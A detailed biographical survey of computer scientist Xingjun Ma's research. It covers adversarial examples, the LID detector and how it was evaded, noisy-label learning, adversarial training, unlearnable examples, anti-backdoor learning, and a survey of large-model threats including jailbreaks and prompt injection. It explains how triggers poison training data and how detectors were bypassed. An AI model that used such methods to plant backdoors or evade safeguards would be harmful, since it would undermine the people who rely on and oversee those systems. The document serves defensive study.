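# Xingjun Ma: career and research, from a Melbourne doctorate to trustworthy AI at Fudan University

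## Education and doctoral work at the University of Melbourne

Xingjun Ma is a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai. He studies how machine learning systems fail under attack and how to build systems that resist attacks better. He studied software in China and earned his doctorate in Australia, where he worked for about another three and a half years before moving to Fudan. As a doctoral student, he worked on a simulator that teaches surgeons to drill into the bone around the ear, using a technique he later studied as a security threat.

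| Date | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Jilin University | Bachelor's degree, software |
| 2015 | Tsinghua University | Master's degree, software |
| 2019 | University of Melbourne | PhD, computer science |
| 2019 to about 2021 | University of Melbourne | Postdoctoral research fellow |
| About 2021 to 2022 | Deakin University | Lecturer |
| From about 2022 | Fudan University | Faculty member |

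The dates up to 2019 come from Jilin University's *墨尔本大学马兴军助理讲师学术报告* (2019), which announced a talk by Ma at his old university that December. For his posts after the doctorate, Ma gives only lengths (two years at Melbourne, a year and a half at Deakin), so the dates in the last three rows are calculated from those and may be off by some months. His University of Melbourne staff page, *Dr Daniel Ma*, still lists him, under a different first name, as an honorary fellow in the School of Computing and Information Systems.

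Neither the Jilin announcement nor the staff page gives the title of his thesis or the name of his supervisor. The most likely supervisor is James Bailey, a Melbourne computer scientist who is now an honorary professorial fellow, according to the University of Melbourne's *Prof James Bailey*. Bailey is the last author of both papers on surgical feedback that Ma led in 2017, and computer scientists usually list the senior member of the team last. Bailey also works on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how many dimensions data seem to fill around a point, which became important in Ma's next papers.

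### Some basic concepts

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or a list of measurements, into an output, such as a label. It does this using many adjustable numbers called weights. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is on a given example. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight increases. Training computes the gradient, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps thousands of times.

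With the weights held fixed, the gradient can also be used to measure how the loss changes as the *input* changes. An attacker who slightly alters the pixels of a photograph to increase the loss may get the network to mislabel a picture that looks unchanged to a person. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In the abstract of his 2019 talk at Jilin University, Ma called this weakness surprising and expressed concern about it in face recognition, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

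Other attacks come earlier, during training. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Poisoning is also the usual way to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, a classifier might work normally except on photographs with a certain small sticker in the corner.

Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with human intentions, values and rules. Trustworthy AI, Ma's name for his field, is the broader study of how to make AI systems secure, robust, explainable, privacy-preserving and fair.

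### Feedback for trainee ear surgeons

The temporal bone is the part of the skull that houses the ear. In a cortical mastoidectomy, a common operation, the surgeon drills away air-filled bone behind the ear to treat chronic infection or make way for a cochlear implant, and must avoid the facial nerve. The University of Melbourne had built a virtual reality simulator for practising the operation. A computer displays a three-dimensional temporal bone, and a haptic handle pushes back against the user's hand to imitate the resistance of bone under the drill.

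Trainees on such a machine can repeat an operation as often as they like without hurting anyone, but they can also repeat their mistakes, so an experienced surgeon still has to stand by and correct them. Bailey and the ear surgeon Stephen O'Leary, with their colleagues, wanted software to do some of that correcting. Ma joined this work, which the US Office of Naval Research partly funded.

In *Adversarial Generation of Real-time Feedback with Neural Networks for Simulation-Based Training*, Ma, Wijewickrema and colleagues (2017) began with the requirements for useful advice. It has to arrive within about a second, before the trainee's next move, and be an instruction the trainee can carry out. It should also concern at most one or two aspects of technique, because trainees cannot attend to more while drilling. Existing methods fell short of these requirements. A "ghost" drill that replays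 an expert's movements is simple, but beginners struggle to keep up with it. An earlier method called split voting was fast but gave rather weak advice. Another method treated the task as an integer linear program, a kind of optimisation problem for which exact solvers exist, and gave good advice but about half a minute too late.

Ma and colleagues analysed skill in terms of strokes, each a continuous movement of the drill without an abrupt change of direction. They described each stroke with six numbers, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1: length, speed, acceleration, duration, straightness and force. Advice tells the novice to change one of these. For example, if a novice's stroke has a force of 0.2 and the same stroke with a force of 0.5 would pass for an expert's, the advice is to increase force.

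The method first trains a small neural network, with a single hidden layer, to tell expert strokes from novice strokes. This training happens offline, before any trainee uses the simulator, and the weights stay frozen afterwards.

When a trainee makes a novice-like stroke, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the stroke's six measurements, with "expert" as the target class, and adjusts them to reduce the loss. It repeats this until the measurements settle, then gives the trainee the difference between the original and final strokes as advice.

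In this bare form the procedure has two faults. It tends to change all six measurements at once, and it can push them to values that no hand could produce. Against the first fault Ma and colleagues added a penalty to the loss J:

J′ = J + λ‖x − x₀‖₁

Here x₀ is the stroke as the trainee made it, x is the altered stroke, and the last term, the L1 penalty, is the total distance that the measurements have moved, multiplied by a constant λ. Each unit of distance therefore adds the same penalty. A measurement returns to its original value if the gain from moving it is smaller than the penalty, so only the most helpful changes remain. With λ set to 1, the advice contained one change on average, and the network still gave the altered stroke a probability above 0.7 of being an expert's. If several changes remain, a final check tests them and keeps the best.

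The cure for unrealistic values is a bounded update. Each measurement has a lower bound a and an upper bound b, and the program uses only the sign of the gradient, ignoring its size. If raising the measurement would lower the loss, the measurement moves a fixed fraction ε of the way to its upper bound:

x ← x + ε(b − x)

If lowering the value would help, it moves the same fraction of the way down to the lower bound a, x ← x − ε(x − a). For example, suppose that force is measured from 0 to 1, that more of it makes the stroke look more expert, and that ε = 0.1. A force of 0.2 is 0.8 below the upper bound, so the first step adds 0.08 and gives 0.28. The next adds a tenth of the remaining 0.72 and gives 0.352. The steps keep shrinking, so the force can never pass 1. The experiments used a far smaller ε of 0.0001, at which going from 0.2 to 0.5 takes about 4,700 steps. Setting both bounds to the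 present value fixes a measurement, which is useful for something like a trainee's previous experience that advice can't change.

### How well the advice scored

Seven experts and 12 novices performed two procedures on the simulator: cortical mastoidectomy, which yielded about 60,000 strokes, and posterior tympanotomy, which requires quite different skills and yielded about 14,000. Ma and colleagues set aside all of one novice's strokes, trained the network on everyone else's, and then generated advice for that novice, whose strokes, like a new trainee's, were not in the training data. They limited every method to one change per stroke.

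They scored the advice by changing the data for each novice stroke as advised, then checking whether a classifier labelled the result an expert stroke. Testing advice with the same network that generated it would inflate the score, so they used six classifiers of different types, including a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression. The table gives the unweighted average of the six scores and the time taken to generate one piece of advice.

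| Method | Judged expert, mastoidectomy | Judged expert, tympanotomy | Seconds, mastoidectomy | Seconds, tympanotomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random change | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Split voting | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Integer linear program | 0.75 | 0.83 | 31.738 | 27.760 |
| Neural network method | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.142 | 0.121 |

The neural network method and the integer linear program give advice of about equal quality. Each did best when evaluated by a model of its own kind. On mastoidectomy, 86% of the neural network method's altered strokes passed when a neural network evaluated them, compared with 72% of the integer linear program's. When a random forest evaluated them, the integer linear program, which is itself based on a random forest, led by 87% to 82%. Without those two evaluators, the gap between the methods is two percentage points or less on either procedure.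 The main advantage of the neural network method is that it is more than 200 times faster, which brings advice of this quality within the one-second limit.

In *Providing Effective Real-time Feedback in Simulation-based Surgical Training*, Ma, Wijewickrema and colleagues (2017) took a similar approach but replaced the neural network with a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose votes are combined. Each tree sorts strokes by simple tests, such as whether the force is above 0.5, so each path that ends in "expert" defines a box in the space of measurements. The most expert-like strokes lie where the most boxes overlap. Finding that place exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the forest grows, and with 1,000 trees the exact solver took more than four minutes to produce one piece of advice. Ma and colleagues discarded every box that the trainee could not reach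 by a single change, picked a few sample points in each remaining box and looked for the place where the points were densest.

On the mastoidectomy data, this took 0.26 seconds, compared with 32.07 for the exact solution, and both turned 89% of novice strokes into expert ones. The test was easier, though, because the advice was evaluated with the same forest that produced it.

All of these figures are based on classifier outputs. No trainee heard any of the advice, and no surgeon assessed whether an altered stroke would have been a better way to drill. The number of people was also small, however many strokes they made, and it is not quite clear who the beginners were. The neural network paper calls them novice surgeons, while Ma and colleagues' poster for the random forest paper calls them students.

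### What happened when trainees used it

The neural network paper ended with a plan for user studies, and a later study tested the method on the Melbourne simulator with 14 medical students. By then the software had a separate network for each region of the bone, because surgeons drill faster and harder in open areas than beside a nerve. It gave spoken advice, such as "decrease force", only after the same correction had come up several times in a row. The students first performed a mastoidectomy without help. They then practised with guidance on four virtual bones, three of which were new to the software, and repeated the first operation unaided later that day.

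A surgeon who scored the operations blind rated them significantly higher after training, on a checklist of 22 items (p = 0.001) and on a broader scale of 10 (p = 0.002). The advice was about as accurate on the three new bones as on the one that supplied the training data.

That is much better evidence than a classifier's output, but it does not isolate the effect of Ma's method. The students also received step-by-step guidance, warnings when they came close to delicate structures, and advice on magnification and drill size, and no comparison group practised without any of this help. The researchers justified this by saying that an earlier trial had already shown practice alone to be insufficient for beginners. That randomised trial, published in 2019, did find that feedback during training was essential for both acquiring and retaining surgical skill. The evidence for the whole package of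 automatic feedback is therefore fairly good, but it is unknown how much of the benefit came from the neural network's feedback on force and speed.

Later work elsewhere also suggests some caution about how much immediate feedback helps. Gale, Baker-Matsuoka and Nisky (2025), in *Effect of Performance Feedback Timing on Motor Learning for a Surgical Training*, had 42 novices guide a ring along a virtual wire, a standard exercise for robotic surgery. Those who felt and saw their errors in real time kept the ring in position better on the tightly curved stretches, but not over the whole course. OR Manager's *AI in the OR can sharpen skills, but humans make the lessons* (2025) summarises a randomised trial of an AI tutor for neurosurgery, in which students learned most when a human instructor tailored the software's feedback to them.

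### An attack put to good use

The neural network paper uses "adversarial" literally in its title. Other researchers had shown in 2013 that one could freeze a trained image classifier and use its gradient to alter an input until the classifier was confidently wrong. An attacker wants the change to be too small to see, even if it touches every pixel or produces an image that could never occur in nature. Ma and colleagues adopted the procedure, citing its origin, but needed changes large enough for a trainee to act on, confined to one measurement and within the range of a human hand. They used an L1 penalty and bounds to enforce these requirements.

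The similarity to adversarial examples also reveals a weakness in the 2017 evaluation. An adversarial example crosses a classifier's boundary without becoming what the classifier takes it for. A stroke altered by the 2017 method might therefore be better, or it might only fool the network. Using six judges reduces this problem but does not remove it, since an input that fools one model often fools others. Ma and colleagues came close to this point when they attributed their method's uneven scores to the judges' "varying resistance" to adversarial generation. In their work on a drilling tutor, this was a passing explanation for the variance, but within a year Ma was publishing on that resistance as a problem in its own right.

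## Adversarial examples, robust training and data protection, 2018 to 2021

In January 2018, while still a doctoral student at Melbourne, Ma published a paper that treated adversarial examples as a security problem. Over the next three years, at Melbourne and then as a lecturer at Deakin University, he worked on detecting them, training networks that resist them, learning from wrongly labelled data, and altering photographs so that networks cannot learn from them. James Bailey and Yisen Wang, who was at Tsinghua University when the work began, co-wrote all four main papers.

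### Detecting an attack by counting dimensions

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) starts from the geometry of images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, but real photographs lie close to surfaces with far fewer dimensions, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional object in a three-dimensional room. An attacker can change every pixel, so an adversarial example will probably fall just off such a surface, where its neighbours spread out in many more directions.

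Michael Houle of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, one of the paper's authors, had developed the theory of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which puts a number on this. Along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a flat sheet the number rises fourfold, and in m dimensions it rises 2^m times. Where the dimension is high, then, most of a point's neighbours are almost as far away as the furthest one. The estimator needs only the distances r₁ to r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

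LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k)]

If a point has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, dividing by the largest distance gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The natural logarithms of these ratios are −1.386, −0.693 and 0. Their mean is −0.693, and the LID, which is the negative reciprocal of the mean, is about 1.4. For neighbours bunched near the edge, at 3.2, 3.6 and 4, the logarithms average −0.110, which gives an LID of about 9.1.

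To turn this into a detector, Ma and colleagues ran each image through a trained network and recorded the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. At each layer, they computed an LID score from the distances between the image's activations and those of its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a batch of 100 normal images. For one network, this gave each image 26 scores, one per layer. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted scores, to tell adversarial images from harmless ones. The harmless set included images with random noise of the same size as the attack, so that the detector would not treat every disturbance as an attack.

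The tests used three standard sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks) and SVHN (house numbers). The table gives the detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 50% for guessing.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
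| Fast gradient: a single step | 96.9% | 82.4% | 97.6% |
| Iterative, stopping once the network errs | 99.6% | 82.5% | 87.6% |
| Iterative, fixed number of steps | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Saliency map: only the most influential pixels | 92.2% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner: optimised small change | 99.2% | 98.9% | 97.6% |

LID did better in all 15 cases than two earlier measures, data density and the network's uncertainty, whether those were used alone or combined. A detector trained only on the single-step attack still scored 93.3% against the Carlini and Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

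Ma and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by changing the Carlini and Wagner attack to search for images that both fool the classifier and have a low LID. This adaptive attack never got past the full detector on 1,000 images from each dataset, and they concluded that taking LID into account did not help an attacker.

### The objections

About a month later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) overturned that conclusion in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven seemed strong only because they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient. They counted the LID detector among the seven, though they noted that its authors had not proposed it as a defence. An attack on LID computes how to move an image relative to its current nearest neighbours, but the neighbours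 change as the image moves, so the computed direction is soon wrong. The adaptive attack had got stuck for this reason, so its failure was not evidence that evasive images are rare.

Athalye and colleagues easily evaded the detector with high-confidence adversarial examples, which they made without taking the detector into account. An ordinary attack stops as soon as the network's label changes, while a high-confidence attack continues until the network assigns the wrong label by a wide margin. The attack shifted no colour value by more than 1.5% of its range and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector classified 97% of the adversarial images as benign, compared with 98% of untouched ones.

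According to Athalye and colleagues, the LID authors told them privately that they had never intended the classifier as a defence. The LID paper partly supports this, since it calls the detector a proof of concept and leaves attack confidence to future work. But it also presents the failed adaptive attack as evidence of robustness, and that evidence is not valid.

In March 2018, *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) tested whether the detector missed high-confidence examples only because it had not seen them in training. Lu, Chen and Yu trained detectors on the same attack and confidence level that they would face. At the lowest confidence, the detectors reproduced the original success on CIFAR-10, catching 89% of Carlini and Wagner examples. They caught 43% at a confidence setting of 20 and 40% at a setting of 40. Training on a mixture of confidence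 levels gave worse results, with detection below 45% at every level on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detectors still picked up some signal, since AUC on CIFAR-10 stayed above 80%, but a detector that misses more than half of all attacks is of little practical use.

Lu and colleagues also tried transferred attacks, in which the attacker crafts images on one network and uses them against another. On MNIST, the strongest of these attacks fooled the target network and escaped detection about two-thirds of the time. On CIFAR-10, the transferred images were much less effective because the target network still classified most of them correctly.

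Athalye and colleagues had asked whether a high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. The results at high confidence suggest that it is a by-product. LID has outlasted the 2018 detector, and other researchers have since built a lightweight detector on a reinterpreted version of it.

### Learning from wrong labels

Wang moved from Tsinghua to JD AI, the research arm of the Chinese retailer JD.com, and by 2019 he and Ma were working on a more common data problem, mislabelled training examples. Labels in large image datasets often come from the text around a picture on a web page, and many of them are wrong. Wang and Ma had already used LID to study this problem, and found that the dimension of a network's internal representations shrinks while the network learns real patterns and grows again once it starts to memorise wrong labels.

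In *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) dropped LID for a simpler method, a change to the loss function. Ma was still at Melbourne, and he and Wang contributed equally. They had noticed that wrong labels harm the learning of some classes more than others. When 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, a network trained in the usual way still classified more than 90% of test images correctly in an easy class, but only about 60% in a hard one. So besides memorising wrong labels, the network was failing to learn the hard classes from the correct ones.

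The usual loss, cross entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the label. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a wrong label to which the network correctly assigns a low probability can have a very large effect on the weights. Wang and colleagues added a second term with the roles of label and prediction reversed. This term contains log 0, which they replaced with a constant A, set to −4 in the main experiments. The reversed term then equals 4(1 − p), which never exceeds 4. At p = 0.0001, cross entropy is 9.2 and the reversed term is just under 4.

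The reversed term also has a useful mathematical property. Added up over all K possible labels, it gives the same total whatever the network predicts. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other classes, the average loss on the noisy data is therefore

noisy loss = clean loss × (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) − Aη

With ten classes and 60% wrong labels, the loss on the noisy labels is a third of the clean loss plus 2.4. The same network minimises both losses as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. Training with the reversed term alone is slow, so the method uses a weighted sum of both terms.

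On CIFAR-10 with 60% wrong labels, test accuracy rose from 66.6% with ordinary cross entropy to 80.1%, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. Ma and Wang's earlier LID method reached 60.7%, below ordinary training. The improvement was much smaller on naturally occurring errors. On Clothing1M, a collection of a million shop photographs of which only about 62% are labelled correctly, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 71.0%. People confuse knitwear with sweaters far more often than with underwear, and the proof for such uneven errors needs stronger assumptions.

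Researchers are still looking for symmetric losses that tolerate wrong labels, as in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026), which cites the 2019 paper.

### Training on adversarial examples

Athalye and colleagues had found that one kind of defence, adversarial training, held up fairly well. At each step the trainer alters the images, within a fixed limit, to make the loss as large as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those images. An adversarial example is by definition an image that the network got right before the attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* that the network gets some training images wrong even without an attack, and that the standard method treats them like all the others. Ma was by then a postdoctoral fellow at Melbourne,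 and Wang had moved to Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

To find out whether the difference matters, they took a network that misclassified 13% of its training images and retrained it, leaving those images unaltered while attacking the rest. Robustness dropped sharply, but leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unaltered instead had little effect.

Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), therefore gives misclassified images extra weight. Its loss for each image is

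loss = BCE(x̂, y) + λ · KL(x, x̂) · (1 − p)

Here x is the original image, x̂ the altered one and y the label. BCE is a strengthened cross entropy on the altered image. KL measures how much the network's predictions for the two versions differ, p is the probability that it gives the right label on the original, and λ sets the balance. The last factor is 0.1 for an image with p = 0.9 and 0.8 for one with p = 0.2, so the same difference between predictions counts eight times as much for the second image.

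A large network trained with MART on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 57.4% of attacked images at the end of training, when the attack could change pixel values by up to 8 of the 255 colour levels. Standard adversarial training reached 49.3%, and TRADES, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, reached 53.2%. MART's accuracy on ordinary images was 84.2%, about three points below standard adversarial training. Under a different attack, its lead over TRADES narrowed to about three and a half points.

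Following the lesson of 2018, Wang and colleagues also checked their experiments for obfuscated gradients. They confirmed that stronger attacks did more damage, that attackers with full access did better than those without, and that an attack that uses no gradients did no better than the others. Even so, the trained network failed on more than four in ten attacked images. The idea of concentrating on difficult images has lasted, and a later paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness*, uses a similar term to regularise the less robust examples more heavily.

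### Photographs that teach a network nothing

By early 2021 Ma was at Deakin and Wang at Peking University. Hanxun Huang of the University of Melbourne was lead author of their next paper, *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), and released its code. The paper concerns someone who posts photographs online and does not want a company to train a model on them. The owner can alter the pictures before uploading them, but cannot control the training or change the pictures afterwards.

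An obvious idea is to add adversarial noise, which makes the loss large. It works poorly when each picture gets its own noise, because the network learns from the pictures anyway. Huang and colleagues did the reverse and chose noise that makes the loss small. An image with almost no loss gives almost no gradient, so training on it barely changes the weights. Much as Ma's surgical feedback method altered a drill stroke, this one alters a photograph until the network is nearly certain of the right label. In symbols, the method solves

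min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with every entry of δ at most ε

where θ stands for the weights of the network f, L is the loss and δ is the noise added to image x with label y. Adversarial training has a maximum in place of the inner minimum. The program trains a network on the noisy pictures for a few steps (ten for CIFAR-10), adjusts the noise to lower the loss further, and repeats until the network makes almost no errors on them. The limit ε was again 8 colour levels out of 255 for small images, too little for people to notice.

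The noise can be different for every image or the same for all images in a class. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network on clean test images after training on unprotected and fully protected data.

| Dataset | Guessing | Unprotected | Noise per image | Noise per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10% | 96.0% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.8–95.0% | 19.9% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 70.5–71.0% | 14.8% | 4.0% |
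| ImageNet, 100 classes | 1% | 60.4–76.5% | 12.2% | 2.7% |

(The unprotected ImageNet figures differ because the per-image test used a smaller training set.) The noise also worked against types of network that were not used to make it.

These figures apply when every picture in the training set carries the noise. When only 80% did, accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered to about 87%. A network trained on the other 20% alone reached 84%, so the protected pictures had contributed very little. Owners can therefore use the noise to make their own pictures of little use to a model, but the model can still learn from other people's pictures.

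Huang and colleagues protected the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition training set of 10,575. The resulting system recognised those 50 in only 16% of clean photographs, against 86% for everyone else. But many face systems do verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A network can learn to do that from other people's faces, and verification still worked well on the 50. Only protecting the entire dataset reduced verification to near chance.

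### How well the protection has lasted

Huang and colleagues reported a serious weakness in their method: adversarial training on the protected CIFAR-10 pictures brought accuracy back to about 85%. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) helps to explain why. It reports that networks trained on protected pictures mostly learn features of the noise, which are easier to pick up than the contents of the picture, and that altering a single pixel can be enough to create such a shortcut. Anything that destroys the shortcut forces the network to learn from the contents instead.

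Ordinary image compression can remove most of the protection. In tests reported in *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024), a network trained on CIFAR-10 with the 2021 noise scored 10.1%. After JPEG compression of the pictures at quality 50, it scored 87.8%, compared with 90.9% for unprotected pictures compressed in the same way. Later kinds of noise have shown similar weaknesses. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) describes how random sharpening and frequency filtering defeated a method that blurs each class differently. Another critique, *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023), echoes the title of the paper that broke the LID detector. Scrapers also have an advantage over owners because they can keep the pictures until someone finds a way to clean them, while owners have to choose the noise before uploading.

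In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) nevertheless credit the paper with starting research that now extends to text, audio and three-dimensional point clouds. They describe how protection and recovery methods have developed in response to each other, and warn that companies could use unlearnable data against competitors.

Developers now often fine-tune a pretrained network on new pictures, whereas the 2021 experiments on small images used networks trained from scratch. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) and *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) report that existing noise protects poorly against pretrained networks, probably because a network that already recognises real objects relies less on shortcuts. Each paper proposes a stronger kind of noise. The noise in *When Priors Backfire* slightly lowered accuracy even when only 10% to 30% of the pictures carried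 it, a modest advance on the 2021 result for partly protected data.

Researchers now also use the idea to protect photographs from image generators. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of ways to protect pictures, counts a method as successful against these generators if one fine-tuned on someone's photographs produces poor images or fails to reproduce that person.

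## Fudan University: backdoors, large-model safety, students and service

Ma moved to Fudan University in Shanghai between October 2021 and about the middle of 2022. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), which came out that October, still listed him at Deakin. He was at Deakin by early 2021, and his lectureship there lasted a year and a half.

At Fudan, Ma joined the Vision and Learning Lab. He already knew Yu-Gang Jiang, a computer vision researcher at the university. In 2020 they had published a paper with James Bailey and three others on planting backdoors in systems that recognise what happens in a video. Jiang has since been the last, and presumably senior, author on several of Ma's largest projects.

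Ma calls himself an associate professor of computer science. 张 (2026) gives him two other titles in a September 2026 news article, *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*. They are full-time mentor at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and young researcher (青年研究员) at Fudan's Institute of Trustworthy Embodied AI. Embodied AI controls a physical body, such as a robot. Young researcher is a Fudan rank, and may simply be the Chinese name for his associate professor post.

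### Training a clean model on poisoned data

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker typically adds a trigger, such as a small checkerboard, to some of the training pictures and labels them all as one target class. Li and colleagues compared six attacks, and on CIFAR-10 four of them succeeded almost every time when only 0.5% of the training pictures, or 250 out of 50,000, carried the trigger.

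Earlier defences tried to detect a backdoor or remove one from a finished network. Yige Li, then at Xidian University, worked with Ma and others on a way to train a clean network on poisoned data. They assumed that the defender controls the training but does not know which pictures carry the trigger, or how many.

They first poisoned CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the loss on poisoned and clean pictures separately. The loss on the poisoned pictures fell much faster in all nine cases, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. Telling a cat from a dog takes many features, some of them subtle, while a trigger predicts the target label on its own. Unlearnable examples exploit the same tendency of models to learn shortcuts, which here reveals the attack.

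Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) first widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean pictures, and then makes the network unlearn the trigger. It takes this approach because deleting the pictures with the lowest loss after a few passes does not work. Some poisoned pictures still have a high loss at that point, and certain attacks need only 50 or 100 pictures to succeed. Later in training, many clean pictures have a low loss too.

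For the first 20 of 100 passes, the loss for each picture is

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where ℓ is the ordinary cross entropy and γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. A picture with ℓ = 0.8 counts as usual, so training lowers its loss. For a picture with ℓ = 0.3 the sign is negative, and training pushes the loss back up towards 0.5. A cross entropy of 0.5 means that the network gives the label a probability of about 61%, and the clean pictures hover around that level. The poisoned pictures drop too fast for the threshold to hold them. After pass 20, the program isolates the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss.

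In the remaining 80 passes, training minimises

average loss on the other 99% − average loss on the isolated 1%

The minus sign makes the network worse at labelling the isolated pictures, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. Suppose the attacker has poisoned 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures. The program isolates only 500, so at least 4,500 poisoned pictures stay in the data the network still learns from. The method can still work because the network learns the same link from every poisoned picture, so unlearning it on a few hundred counteracts the rest.

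The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, five on a set of traffic signs and four on part of ImageNet. "Success" is the share of pictures with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's class, and "accuracy" is the share of clean pictures that it classifies correctly.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Traffic signs success | Traffic signs accuracy | ImageNet success | ImageNet accuracy |
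|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 83.6% | 99.4% | 96.8% | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 75.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% | 87.7% | 93.1% | 82.6% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 24.4% | 76.6% | 21.9% | 83.0% | 19.9% | 77.5% |
| Neural attention distillation | 20.4% | 80.4% | 19.2% | 87.0% | 13.4% | 81.8% |
| ABL | 7.7% | 84.8% | 7.3% | 95.3% | 6.0% | 86.9% |

The runner-up, neural attention distillation, was an earlier method by Li, Ma and others. The three competing methods also need some data that the defender knows to be clean, while ABL does not. When the training set contained no poisoned data, ABL lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

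Unlearning also worked better than discarding the suspicious pictures. The checkerboard attack still succeeded 11% of the time in a test where the researchers removed the most suspicious 20% of the data and retrained from scratch, compared with 3% for ABL.

The method is weaker against triggers that look like part of the scene. An attack that faintly blends a second image into the whole picture still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time, depending on the dataset. Li and colleagues suspect that such triggers are hard to isolate because clean photographs contain similar patterns. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ABL cut the success rates of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. At 70% poisoning, two of the four succeeded more than 60% of the time, although the researchers point out that nobody should train on such a dataset.

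All ten attacks were older than the defence, so none was designed to evade it. This matters because Ma's LID detector had also looked strong until others attacked it properly. The obvious way around ABL is a trigger that networks learn slowly. Li and colleagues argue that such a trigger would defeat the attacker's purpose because it would either work less well or require many more poisoned pictures. Two of their ten attacks slowed the learning somewhat, and ABL reduced the success of both to below 0.1%. That supports the argument, but an attacker who set out to slow the learning might do better.

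ABL became a standard point of comparison. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, a 2023 paper by another team, treats ABL as one of two representative defences that work during training. Both defences split the data into clean and polluted pools, while the 2023 method keeps revising the split as training goes on.

### A survey of large-model safety

Most of the work so far concerned small classifiers that researchers trained from scratch. By 2025 Ma's main subject was the safety of large models, which developers train once on vast amounts of data and then use for many tasks. In February of that year, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety at Scale*, brought out a survey of the subject with 48 authors. It has a chapter on each of six kinds of system:

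- vision foundation models, general-purpose image models that developers adapt to particular tasks;
- large language models;
- vision-language pre-training models, such as CLIP, which match pictures with descriptions;
- vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text;
- diffusion models, which generate images;
- agents, which use a large model to plan and carry out tasks.

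Within this scheme, the survey sorts attacks by type and reviews the defences against each, where any exist. Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors carry over from older research. Other attacks are more specific to large models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injection hides instructions in material the model will read. Energy-latency attacks use inputs that make a model waste time and electricity. Extraction attacks copy a model or recover its training data. The scheme lets someone responsible for a particular system look up the threats to it in one place, but the same type of attack appears in several chapters.

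An early version of the survey counted 20 safety papers from 2021, 24 from 2022, 123 from 2023 and 223 from 2024, according to a reader's summary, *Reading Note*. The current version covers 706 papers.

Ma and colleagues name three main gaps: comprehensive safety evaluations, effective defences that work at scale, and sustainable ways of handling data. They also call for international collaboration. In September 2025 they published a 230-page edition in the series *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security*, and Ma keeps a companion list of papers online. The latest revision of the free version dates from 14 April 2026. Its file is the same size as the August 2025 version, so the changes were probably small.

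### Backdoors in models that read and see

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) extends Ma's work on backdoors to vision-language models, in line with the survey's call for better evaluations. It is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, from Fudan, Singapore Management University and the University of Melbourne. Earlier studies had assumed different attackers and measured different kinds of harm, so their results were hard to compare. The benchmark applies the same tests to 12 attack methods on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion weights.

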